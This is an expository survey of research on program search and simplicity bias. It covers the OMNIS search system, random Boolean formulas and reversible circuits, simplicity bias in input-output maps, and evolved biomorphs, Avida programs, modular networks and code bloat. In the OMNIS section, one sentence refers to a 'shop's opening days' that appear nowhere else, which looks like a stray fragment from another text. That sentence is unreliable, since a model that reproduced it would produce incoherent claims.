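Methods that infer part of the program from the data avoid the exponential amount of computation needed to search by score, but they miss some programs. Silva proves that every polynomial-time method has this limitation if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography relies on them. For each such method, there is a family of targets on which it almost always fails, even though every target in the family has a short, fast program.

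Even if a short program can reproduce an environment exactly, a search may have no practical way of finding it. Cryptography provides an example. If one-way functions exist, a procedure can stretch a short secret number into a long sequence that no fast method can distinguish from coin flips. The procedure and the secret number together make a short program for the sequence. But no fast method can regularly find short programs for such sequences, because it could then tell them apart from real coin flips, which almost never have one.

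### Programs for 3,914 sequences

Silva also built a search system, OMNIS, and ran it on 3,914 sequences for up to ten minutes each. Some were integer sequences, mostly from an online encyclopedia, with each term replaced by its remainder after division by a small number. The others came from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update according to the states of their neighbours. OMNIS combines several strategies, including one that infers how a program's steps connect before testing the program. Because the search is directed, its results show which sequences have short programs that a well-designed method can find, rather than what blind trial and error would find.

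A program had to pass two tests. First, it had to reproduce all the observed terms in fewer bits than the terms themselves take. Second, a vote among the programs that fitted those terms, weighted toward shorter programs, had to predict every term in a block withheld from OMNIS. The block contained at least 20 terms and at least a quarter of the sequence.

OMNIS recovered programs for 2,383 of the 3,914 sequences, or 61 per cent. But many automata produce the same sequence, and only 2,095 of the targets were distinct. OMNIS recovered 606 of these, or 29 per cent. The 256 simplest automata, for instance, produce only 35 different sequences in their middle column. OMNIS recovered 244 of the 256, but these cover 29 of the 35 sequences. It recovered 456 of the 1,471 sequences that did not come from automata.

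OMNIS had its most striking success with Rule 30, an automaton whose middle column looks random. It found a 74.5-bit program that correctly predicted all 125 hidden terms. Coin flips would do this with probability 2^(−125). The program updates a 512-bit block and reads one of the bits. Rule 30's pattern keeps widening, so a program with a fixed-size block may not match it forever, and Silva makes no claim about longer runs. Rule 30 was also one of the targets used to develop the system.

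The two tests disagreed in 44 cases. In 17, the program compressed the observed terms but failed to predict the rest. In the other 27, it predicted correctly but was too long. One of these 27 was the sequence that records whether each number has an odd or even number of divisors, where the program was less than half a bit too long to pass. When the sequence instead recorded the remainder after dividing the number of divisors by something larger than 2, the same 104 terms carried more information, and a 97.7-bit program passed. The shop's opening days also carried too little information for the rule to beat a plain table.

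To check for false successes, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences and ran OMNIS on the results. OMNIS accepted none of the 201 shuffled sequences that had a varied mixture of terms. It accepted six of the other 120, but these were nearly constant or strongly biased, so they still had short descriptions after shuffling.

Silva thinks the timing of the failures supports the view that the computation needed for search grows exponentially. OMNIS either found a program before the limit or, with six exceptions, ran for about ten minutes without finding one. This is weak evidence, because the system's internal deadlines also affect the times. Longer programs took longer to find, but mostly because OMNIS tries its strategies in a fixed order. Within each of the four largest groups of programs, length had little effect on time, and Silva doesn't treat the overall rise as a measure of the computation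 needed.

In the other failures, the program was no shorter than the data, or a short program existed but none of the strategies could reach it. Some successes are also less interesting than they look. OMNIS recovers the exponents of the Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two) when its input shows only whether each exponent is odd or even. The exponents are themselves prime, so all of them except 2 are odd. OMNIS fails when the input gives remainders after division by any larger number.

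## What randomly drawn programs compute (1998 to 2026)

Levin search and OMNIS yield only programs that have passed a filter. Researchers have also drawn programs at random and recorded what each one computes, regardless of its score. Their results show what kinds of programs a search selects from.

In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) studied what logical formulas compute. These formulas combine yes/no inputs using AND, OR and their opposites, NAND and NOR. With three inputs, a formula can compute any of 256 truth tables. Langdon and Poli ran every formula of up to 13 symbols, and 10 million random formulas at each of several greater lengths.

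Very short formulas can't compute the harder tables. Once formulas are long enough, the share that compute such a table rises quickly and then stays about the same as length increases. For easy tables, the share starts high and falls to a stable level. Since the number of formulas grows roughly exponentially with length, so does the number that solve any given task. Langdon and Poli found this pattern on 261 problems, including some with six inputs and one about steering an artificial ant, but didn't claim that it proves a general rule.

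The stable shares are very unequal. With six inputs there are 2^64 possible tables, and only two give the same answer in every row, yet 18.6 per cent of the random formulas computed one of those two. Langdon and Poli also scored formulas on parity, where the right answer is "yes" if an even number of inputs are yes. About 90 per cent got exactly 32 of the 64 rows right. Any formula that ignores an input must score exactly 32, because changing that input always changes the right answer but never the formula's output. Randomly filled tables would also average 32, but with a standard deviation of 4, compared with 0.34 for the formulas. No formula in the samples scored above 37.

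These figures depend on the language. Adding XOR, which gives "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is "yes", raised the standard deviation to 0.92. Some random formulas then solved the parity task completely.

### How long programs lose their inputs

William Langdon later proved a more extreme result for programs that are lists of instructions acting on a small memory. Most of these programs compute constants, meaning they give the same output for every input (Langdon 2003, *How many Good Programs are there?*).

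This happens because ordinary instructions destroy information. The result of "x AND y" is "no" for three of the four combinations of x and y, so you can't tell from a "no" which of the three produced it. Once two inputs lead to identical memory contents, every later instruction treats them identically. The number of different memory contents that the inputs lead to therefore never rises as the program runs, and in a long enough random program it almost always falls to one.

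According to *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs*, 90 per cent of programs compute constants when their length is

1.6 × n × 2^N instructions,

where n is the number of input bits and N is the number of bits of memory. With 2 input bits and 8 bits of memory, this is about 820 instructions. With 20 bits of memory, it is already about 3.4 million, so this formula has little relevance to programs with a realistic amount of memory. For random or average computing devices, the same paper has a much smaller upper bound on the length at which the distribution settles, (15.3 + 2.30m)/log I. Here m is the number of output bits and I is the number of different instructions, and the size of the memory doesn't matter.

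The result also requires that programs can overwrite their inputs. Langdon and Poli's formulas can read any of the original inputs at any point, which probably explains why only 18.6 per cent of them were constant.

Langdon describes the programs that don't compute constants as "mostly parsimonious", meaning that much shorter programs could do the same job. A long random program usually has structure in one sense but not another, because its behaviour is very regular even though its text is noise. A filter for almost any interesting task would reject the programs that compute constants, and those that passed would come from the rest, which also tend to behave more simply than their length suggests.

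The exception is a language whose instructions destroy no information. Langdon (2018), in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal*, studied circuits made of CCNOT gates, which flip the signal on one wire if two other wires are both on. Applying the same gate twice restores the original signals, so the gate loses no information. Each gate only rearranges the possible patterns of signals, and Langdon proved that after enough random gates, every rearrangement the gates can produce is equally likely. If the circuit has at least one spare wire, its output tables are also spread almost evenly, much like the unbiased search in the sixteen-row example.

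Random reversible circuits are biased towards Langdon's simple test task only when they are short, because a few gates can't do anything very complicated. The task has six inputs, two of which select which of the other four to pass on. The smallest solution has five gates. Random circuits of five gates solved the task about 3 times in 100 million, and circuits of ten gates about 10 times in 100 million. For very long circuits, the theoretical figure is 2^(−64), about 2 trillion times lower than at ten gates.

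Rare solutions don't necessarily make a task hard for a search that uses scores. Langdon sampled at least a million random circuits of each length with six spare wires and found no solutions. But evolving a population of 500 circuits, with 20 gates and six spare wires, produced a solution in each of ten runs.

Langdon's programs always halt, but programs in a universal language can run forever. In *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity* (2021), Lemus, Acuña and colleagues sampled 13.8 million halting programs from the 123 million shortest programs in a small universal language with loops. Even though the language is universal, these programs did very little. Almost a third output nothing, the longest output was 19 bits, and all of them halted within nine steps, although the limit was 10,000.

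### A limit on the probability of complex outputs

Levin's coding theorem connects probability with simplicity, but only for universal machines. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for ordinary systems, or maps, that turn every input into an output:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

P(x) is the share of inputs that produce the output x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. In practice, K(x) has to be estimated. The resulting pattern, called simplicity bias, is that randomly chosen inputs produce a given simple output far more often than a given complex one.

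The proof uses the same kind of code as the harder half of Levin's proof, but it is easier because every run ends. A program can therefore run the map on every input and count exactly how often each output occurs. Decoding a codeword requires the map, so a common output can still be complex if the map takes many bits to describe.

Dingle and colleagues estimated K(x) with a form of Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and counts its distinct patterns. This method can't detect every kind of order, and would rate the digits of pi as complex, for instance.

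The bound has five conditions. The map's description must be short compared with its outputs. The map must have many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. It can't be linear, because a linear map doesn't favour any output over another. It also mustn't produce many outputs like the digits of pi, whose complexity the compression method would overestimate.

They estimated a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity of any output. If a map has 2^20 outputs and the most complex one has a complexity of 40 bits, a is 0.5, and the upper limit on probability halves with every two extra bits of complexity. The default guess for b is zero, though a small sample usually gives a better value.

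| Map | Input | Output | a | Share of outputs that half of all inputs produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 bases | Which bases pair up | 0.32 | under 0.1% |
| Daily rhythm in a cell | 15 settings in a set of equations | Whether a concentration rises or falls at 50 times | 0.31 | 2% |
| Trading model | Random price movements | Whether a price is above or below its usual value at 40 times | 0.60 | 0.6% |
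| Plant growth rules | Rules of up to nine symbols | A branching shape | 0.13 | 3% |
| Random matrix | 32 bits | 32 bits | – | under 0.1% |

In the first four maps, the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, at about the predicted rate. The random matrix, a deliberate counterexample, contains 1,024 random numbers, each 1 or −1. Each output bit depends on whether a sum of the input bits, weighted by these numbers, is negative. This map was as strongly biased as RNA folding, but the outputs it favoured were no simpler than the others. The matrix takes far more bits to describe than any output does, so it can make an arbitrary pattern common.

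Dingle and colleagues built matrices by choosing one row and shifting it by one place for each new row. Simplicity bias appeared only if the first row was very simple. By the same reasoning, a programming language with many arbitrary rules could strongly favour some programs without favouring simple ones. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* confirms that nobody yet knows exactly which systems have simplicity bias.

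The estimates of complexity are another weak point. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) compared five common measures, including two based on Lempel-Ziv compression. They point out that tests on uniformly random strings reveal little about strings of low or intermediate complexity, because such strings are extremely rare among random ones. They sampled every level of complexity equally and found that the measures differ in the range that matters for simplicity bias. Dingle and colleagues had checked that their main results held with other measures, so the general pattern doesn't seem to depend on the choice of measure, though an output's exact position on their complexity scale does.

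### Simple but rare outputs

The bound prevents complex outputs from being common, but simple outputs can still be rare, and some never occur. On a universal machine, the shortest program for x guarantees it a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)). A less powerful map may be unable to run that program, or may need a much longer input to produce x.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but rare outputs in all four maps they examined. They measured the effect by guessing, for pairs of outputs, that the one with lower estimated complexity was more probable. A blind guess would be right half the time. In one test they got the pairs by running random inputs, and in the other they drew them from a list of the outputs with equal probability.

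| Map | Correct, pairs from random inputs | Correct, pairs from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machine with a few internal states | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series from the World Bank | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The 63 per cent is the most reliable figure in the last column, because the lists for the other three maps left out many rare outputs.

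Complexity predicts probability better for outputs from random inputs because random inputs seldom produce outputs that are simple but rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why. Suppose a simple map takes inputs of n bits, and an output x has a complexity of 10 bits but a probability of only 2^(−30). Then 2^(n−30) inputs produce x. Describing x takes 10 bits, and specifying one of these inputs takes another n − 30 bits, so each of them can be compressed to about n − 20 bits. Only about one input in a million can be compressed by that much, so all the outputs that fall this far below the bound have a combined probability of at most about a millionth, however many there are.

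Simplicity bias therefore doesn't make a search favour all simple solutions. A task could have a very simple solution that the search almost never proposes, because the search's language has no convenient way to write it.

### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

In biology, the genome corresponds to program A in Mayer's thought experiment, and the molecule or body that develops from it to program B. Mutations change A, while natural selection filters B. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) asked in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* whether this arrangement could explain why so many biological structures are symmetric.

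They started with proteins that join into larger complexes. As a measure of complexity, they counted the types of binding surface needed to build each complex. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, since each protein sticks to the next in the same way. Among 1,778 known complexes of six units, the most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric, and the top three accounted for 76.8 per cent of the complexes.

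This could be because symmetric complexes work better. To see what happens when symmetry gives no advantage, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of flat shapes made of square tiles. The genome was a string of bits that specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which sides stuck together. Any shape of exactly 16 tiles had the maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 are about a millionth of the total, but they made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes in 50,000 runs.

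The frequencies in the evolutionary runs closely matched those from 100 million random genomes, so the symmetry came from what mutations tend to produce, not from the filter, which accounted only for the shapes' size. A symmetric shape repeats the same few kinds of tile, which leaves much of the genome free to vary, like the unread bits after a short program.

The evidence about real proteins is less direct, because nobody can rerun their evolution with every shape equally fit. Johnston and colleagues argue that the bias in what mutations produce is the main explanation, because the real complexes show almost the same relation between frequency and complexity as the tiles. They concede that the closeness of the match is probably partly due to chance.

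RNA allows a better comparison, because software can predict how any sequence will fold. Sequences of 30 bases can fold into about 3 million structures, of which 17,603 appear in a database of natural RNA. The more often random sequences fold into a structure, the more often it tends to occur in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.92 for sequences of 100 bases, when structures were grouped into broader classes of shape.

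Johnston and colleagues found the simplicity bias in a model of yeast cell division as well as in shapes. They chose random values for 156 parameters in the model and recorded how the concentration of an important protein complex changed over time. The curve for normal yeast was both the simplest they found and the most common.

### When the commoner form wins

In the tile simulations, all the competing shapes were equally fit. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, tested whether the bias could outweigh a difference in fitness. They used biomorphs, branching figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented to show how much selection can achieve. Nine whole numbers determine each figure. The first eight define a set of lines, and the ninth sets the number of drawing rounds.

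Martin and colleagues drew the figures for all 46,118,408 genomes within a limited range and projected them onto a grid of 30 by 30 pixels. This gave about 9.8 million distinct figures. About 9 million of these came from only two genomes each, while some simple figures came from around 100,000. One reason simple figures came from more genomes is that a figure with few rounds of drawing doesn't use all the lines, so the numbers that define the unused lines can take any value. But the bias towards simple figures remained, on a smaller scale, when Martin and colleagues fixed the number of rounds.

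They then let a population evolve in which only three figures could survive. Every individual started with the first. The second was fitter than the first, and the third was the fittest, but a mutation of the first was about 50 times as likely to produce the second as the third. With 500 individuals and the mutation rate they used, the second figure would arise on average about once every 230 generations, and the third about once every 11,700. The second figure usually took over the population before the third appeared. Making the third figure fitter couldn't change this, because fitness has no effect until a figure appears.

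The set-up favoured this result. No single mutation could turn the second figure into the third, and every other figure was lethal, so a population that had settled on the second figure was practically stuck. The fitter figure would have a better chance in an environment with more routes between good solutions, or in a much larger population. The simulation also used two figures with very different frequencies. Martin and colleagues note that most of the figures in Dawkins's book are complex and have about two genomes each, so this bias would not arise among them.

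### Comparing survivors with unfiltered programs

Because simplicity bias acts before the filter, a search can produce orderly programs whatever the task is. Order in a survivor is therefore not enough to show that the survivor reflects its environment, as Mayer expected. To find out how much the filter contributed, we can compare survivors with programs that the same search proposed but nobody filtered. For any kind of structure,

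P(structured | passes) / P(structured) = P(passes | structured) / P(passes).

If this ratio is close to 1, the filter did not make the structure more common. For the symmetry of the 16-tile shapes, the ratio was close to 1 when they were compared only with shapes of the same size.

The comparison has to use what the search actually proposes rather than everything it could produce. Martin and colleagues mention a study of natural RNA molecules of 126 bases, which fall into 68 broad classes of shape. All 68 are among the 96 classes that random sequences produce most often, out of about 10^12 possible classes. The natural shapes look highly selected compared with all possible shapes, but ordinary compared with those that random sequences produce. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* makes the same distinction and predicts that if evolution started again,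 much the same RNA shapes would appear.

A random sequence with the same shape would be unlikely to do the same job in a cell, so selection must still have influenced features of the sequence that the broad class of shape doesn't capture. The result of the comparison therefore depends on which structure we measure.

In the sixteen-row example, the filter's effect is clearer when measured on a specific structure than on simplicity in general. In the biased search, the filter raised the combined share of the ten simplest tables from 50 to about 96 per cent, a ratio of only about 2. But the share of "copy a" rose from 5 to 96 per cent, while the other nine fell to zero. The filter selected "copy a" from the simple tables that the search already favoured.

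A second check is to run the same search with a filter that requires random answers on the 8 tested rows. The ten simplest tables produce only 8 of the 256 possible patterns on those rows, so about 97 per cent of such filters would reject all ten. Almost all survivors would then be tables drawn from the full set, with noise in the untested rows. So in this example, the order in the survivors did depend on the regularity of the environment. A filter that required only a "yes" in the first row would be more like the one for 16 tiles. Five of the ten simplest tables would pass it, and the survivors would be about as simple as the proposals.

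Searches that make small changes need a different baseline, because each proposal depends on the ones before it. To measure one, Martin and colleagues let 2,000 biomorphs mutate for 100,000 generations with every figure equally fit. One common figure appeared in about seven individuals per generation on average, a less common one about once every 28 generations, and a rare one twice in the whole run. On average, these rates matched the share of genomes that produce each figure.

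*Morphological Evolution* reports that, in a simulation of evolving robot bodies, most of the randomly generated bodies in the first generation were branched like trees before any selection, which suggests that the growth rules favour such bodies. Longer, thinner bodies became more common only in later generations, when selection was also acting.

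## Structure built up by step-by-step selection (2000 to 2026)

A search that keeps partial successes starts each attempt from a program that already does something well, rather than from nothing. It can therefore find programs that a search that draws whole programs would practically never find, as long as a chain of acceptable programs leads to them. Without such a chain, the search can't reach a program, however well that program would score. Herbert Simon argued that building on partial successes favours systems made of parts.

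### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Both stop work whenever the phone rings, and any unfinished assembly then falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, so each watch takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces.

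If p is the chance of an interruption while adding one piece, an assembly of k pieces takes on average

((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

steps, including the steps lost to interruptions. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives the derivation and the figures for a chance of 1 in 100. The same formula gives the other two rows.

| Chance of interruption per piece | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
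|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

With one interruption per 100 pieces, Hora is 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. Simon's figure was about 4,000 because he used the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per finished assembly. When interruptions are rare, Tempus is slightly faster, since Hora's method takes at least 1,110 steps.

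Simon concluded that among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". This is a selection effect, like the one that makes a blind search with few trials find mostly simple solutions. It explains why a system has parts that hold together, but not why those parts would match anything in the environment. Hora's groups of ten only have to stay together when a phone call interrupts him. They don't have to do a recognisable job, such as driving the watch's hands.

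In Simon's other example, the environment does supply the parts. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. In Silva's terms, the clicks reduce the coupling width from ten dials to one. Simon thought the watch example probably understates the advantage of partial success, because the parts always arrive in the right order, and the safe example may overstate it.

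In real tasks, a wrong step can also improve the score. Biologists describe this with a fitness landscape, which gives every genome a score. If each of ten mutations helps regardless of the others, a population can acquire them in any of 3,628,800 orders and improve at every step. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when a mutation helps some genomes and harms others. Selection then blocks some orders, and a population may get stuck on a local peak, a genome that no single mutation improves even though better genomes exist.

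Small samples of a landscape don't reveal how serious this problem is. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof that a landscape can have a single peak even if, for almost any pair of sites, each mutation reverses the effect of the other. Populations may also settle on a worse form because mutations produce it more often, as happened with the biomorphs. So it is hard to predict whether partial successes will lead to a good program, and most of the evidence comes from running the search.

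### Information that accumulates in a genome

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, ran such a search with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Programs that perform certain calculations on numbers from their surroundings get more processor time, so they copy themselves faster. The population had 3,600 programs, each with exactly 100 instructions drawn from 28 types.

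They wanted to measure how much information a genome holds about its environment. They replaced the instruction at each position with every alternative and counted how many of the 28 instruction types did no serious harm. A position contributes 0 if any type will do, 1 if only one will, and 1 − log_28(7), or about 0.42, if seven will. They added up these contributions to get the genome's complexity, then corrected the total for interactions between positions.

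In the run they describe in detail, this measure rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions across one evolutionary transition, in which the population acquired a new "gene". The two genomes compared were 203 generations apart. Other ways of calculating the increase gave values between 3.0 and 6.4 instructions. Over the whole run, complexity kept rising except for short corrections after each transition. These corrections occur because the estimate is temporarily too high just after a new genome takes over, when all its copies still share even their useless instructions.

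Adami and colleagues argue that the increase in useful information is inevitable in a fixed environment. Mutations that damage this information disappear because their bearers leave fewer descendants, while mutations that add to it spread. The argument requires a large asexual population in which a program's success depends only on its own genome. They add that simple environments produce only simple genomes, and that genomes can lose information when the environment changes.

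This supports part of Mayer's argument, because the information enters the genome through the filter. However, the measure counts the instructions that matter regardless of whether they have any order, so a genome with 55 arbitrary but indispensable instructions would score as high as one with 55 instructions in neat loops. The "environment" here also includes the computer that runs the programs, so the score includes the instructions a program needs just to copy itself.

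### A function that needed simpler functions

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test whether a complicated ability could evolve without rewards for simpler ones. The ability was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions.

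Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but perform no logic. In the main version of the experiment, programs got extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Other versions left out some of the rewards.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
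|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The last group failed even though its populations tried more different genomes, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that received all the rewards. No particular simpler reward was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tested all 36 ways of withholding one or two of the simpler rewards, with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once in every case.

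They anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be reached through simpler, useful functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The reply is fair, but it also shows how much Mayer's argument depends on how the filter gives credit. EQU is equally regular in all three rows of the table, yet nothing evolved when the filter rewarded only the complete function.

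Not every step had to be an improvement. In one population, the researchers traced every mutation up to the first program that could perform EQU. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The next-to-last step destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. The following mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. In 3 of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. A population can take such a step if the damaged program leaves a few descendants before its competitors replace it.

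The first program in this population to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling them one at a time showed that 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. EQU was built on the stages that the environment rewarded, but those stages didn't remain separate routines, which resembles the spaghetti towers in eukaryote's post. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also broke at least one function that the parent could perform.

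*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues, applied step-by-step search to programs that learn. The search began with empty programs, changed basic mathematical instructions at random, and kept the programs that learned best. It did better than drawing programs entirely at random, and its advantage was greater on tasks where good programs were rarer. It eventually found small neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method people had taken decades to develop. These programs had one routine for setting up, one for predicting and one for learning, but the researchers had fixed that division in advance, so it isn't evidence that selection produces matching parts.

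### Goals that change but share their parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested more directly whether selection produces matching parts, in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs* (2005). They evolved circuits of NAND gates for a task that clearly divides in two. One goal was to output "yes" if x differs from y and z differs from w. A circuit designer would probably compare x with y in one part, compare z with w in another, and combine the results.

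Evolution towards this fixed goal produced working circuits, but they were tangled and had no such parts, even though the task was regular and separable. Kashtan and Alon then changed the goal every 20 generations, alternating between "x differs from y **and** z differs from w" and "x differs from y **or** z differs from w". The circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons, and they reached good solutions faster than under the fixed goal.

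The two goals require different answers in 8 of the 16 possible cases, so a perfect circuit for one gets only half the cases right after a switch. If the circuit has separate parts for the comparisons, changing the final part is enough to repair it. A tangled circuit may need changes in many places, and tangled circuits have fewer descendants. Separate parts lose this advantage if each new goal has nothing in common with the last, because then no part is worth keeping.

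Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later analysed the effect mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). A simpler example shows one way it can happen. Suppose a program outputs ax + by, and selection can adjust a and b. The first goal is to output 1 when x and y are both 1, so any settings with a + b = 1 work. The second goal is to output 1 when x is 1 and y is 2, which requires a + 2b = 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both goals, and with those settings the output doesn't depend on y.

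If the program starts at a = 0 and b = 1 and the first goal never changes, selection does not move it from those settings. If the goals alternate, and the program always moves to the nearest settings that satisfy the current one, b falls by 10 per cent in each full cycle and is about 0.12 after 20 cycles. Alternating the goals removes the connection to y because only programs without it satisfy both goals. If only programs with b = 0.5 had satisfied both, the connection would have remained.

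Changing goals don't always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks that had to alternate between target patterns because of an arms race between hosts and parasites. Modularity didn't increase under any combination of parameters. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time, so they tried involving only half the genes, but that didn't produce modularity either. An earlier model by Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner had produced it with two partly overlapping targets, but that model presented both targets at once instead of in turn, gave genes only discrete levels of activity, and disturbed the networks differently. So partly overlapping targets aren't sufficient in every kind of network.

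### A cost for connections

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another way to obtain separate parts, this time without changing the goal. They evolved neural networks that took input from a simple artificial retina of eight pixels. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a 2024 review, explains that the task is separable because a network can check for objects on the left and right independently, then combine the answers.

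In the control runs, selection favoured only better performance, while in the other runs it also favoured networks with fewer connections. Clune and colleagues penalised connections because real nerves and blood vessels take material and energy to build and maintain.

They compared the networks by a common measure of modularity, Q. For a given division of a network into groups, Q is the share of connections that lie inside a group minus the share expected if the connections were placed at random. For example, suppose a network has two groups of four units, with every pair of units in a group connected and a single connection between the groups. Each group has six connections, so 12 of the 13 connections, or 92 per cent, lie inside a group. The share expected by chance is 50 per cent, so Q is 0.42. With two equal groups, Q can't exceed 0.5. The measure uses whichever division gives the highest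 value, so even a network without real modules usually scores above zero.

After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was about 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. Many of the networks evolved with the cost also split into a left half and a right half, as the task does. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that the networks evolved for performance alone were also slow to adapt to new environments.

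These control runs and Kashtan and Alon's fixed-goal runs are the clearest evidence that a regular task is not enough to give a program matching parts. In both experiments, the task had obvious parts and the filter tested performance on it, but the programs that passed were not divided into those parts. Similarly, Lan and colleagues' search found a counter only when short networks had an advantage.

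Penalizing connections is close to James's assumption, since a network with fewer connections takes fewer bits to write down. But a network can have few connections and still lack modules, because the connections can be spread evenly over the whole network. The penalty produces modules when the network can do its task without the connections between them. If every output depended on complicated combinations of all the inputs, a network with few connections might still not divide into modules.

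*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) examined how scarce connections interact with other causes of modularity. In its simulations, networks of genes evolved towards one pattern of activity for 2,000 generations and then towards two patterns for another 8,000. Modularity increased after the second pattern was introduced, and it increased more in networks with few connections. Randomly disturbing the networks' starting states had a similar effect. A disturbance can expose the harm that a link between two modules does in some conditions, and selection then favours removing the link. In this model, the variety of targets increased modularity, and either scarce connections or random disturbances could strengthen that effect.

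*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) divides explanations into those in which modularity is itself an advantage, for instance because it makes adaptation easier, and those in which it is a side effect of something else, such as gene duplication. The experiments with changing goals belong to the first group, while a penalty on connections produces modules as a side effect of reducing the number of connections. Neither result shows which cause has been more important in nature, but both show that the search or the filter must include more than one fixed, regular task.

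### Programs that grow

In genetic programming, which evolves computer code, programs often become much longer without getting better. Researchers call this code growth or bloat, and have proposed several competing explanations for it. It is evidence against the idea that selection tends to make programs tidier.

Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf proposed in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995) that useless code protects useful code. New programs in this method usually come from crossover, which replaces a random piece of one program with a piece of another. Suppose a program has ten instructions that matter and ten that don't. A change at a random place hits an instruction that matters half the time. With 90 useless instructions instead of ten, this happens 10 per cent of the time, so the program's offspring are more likely to work. Doing the same job with fewer useful instructions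 also reduces the risk. If five instructions out of 100 matter, the risk is 5 per cent. Selection could then favour short working parts inside long programs, even though the score doesn't reward simplicity.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997) that growth needs no protective effect, because most programs with a given score are long. If a language has eight instructions and any that follow a ten-instruction solution are ignored, that solution can be extended into 8 programs of 11 instructions, 64 of 12 and more than a billion of 20, all with the same score. A search that has stopped improving and only has to keep its score will drift towards the lengths where most of the equally good programs are. Langdon and Poli later found growth in searches that used only mutation, so crossover can't be the whole explanation.

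In 1998, Terence Soule and James Foster proposed a third mechanism, based on what crossover can safely remove. Removing a large piece of a program usually takes out something useful, so harmless removals tend to be small. Added pieces can be large, as long as they land somewhere harmless. Surviving offspring are therefore longer than their parents on average. These mechanisms can operate together, and their importance may vary with the language and the type of random change.

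Langdon and Poli's explanation counts the ways to add useless code to a program, as the padding argument for prefix machines does, but here the count favours longer programs rather than shorter ones. In genetic programming the useless instructions remain part of the program, so the many possible harmless additions make the text longer. If the added instructions are varied, the text becomes less regular, but the program's behaviour may stay as simple as before.

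Avida's genomes grew too. Their common ancestor had 50 instructions, and the first programs to perform EQU had between 49 and 356. The system gave longer genomes proportionally more processor time to make up for the extra copying, so length was little direct disadvantage. Not all of the extra length was waste, because it left room for new functions to evolve.

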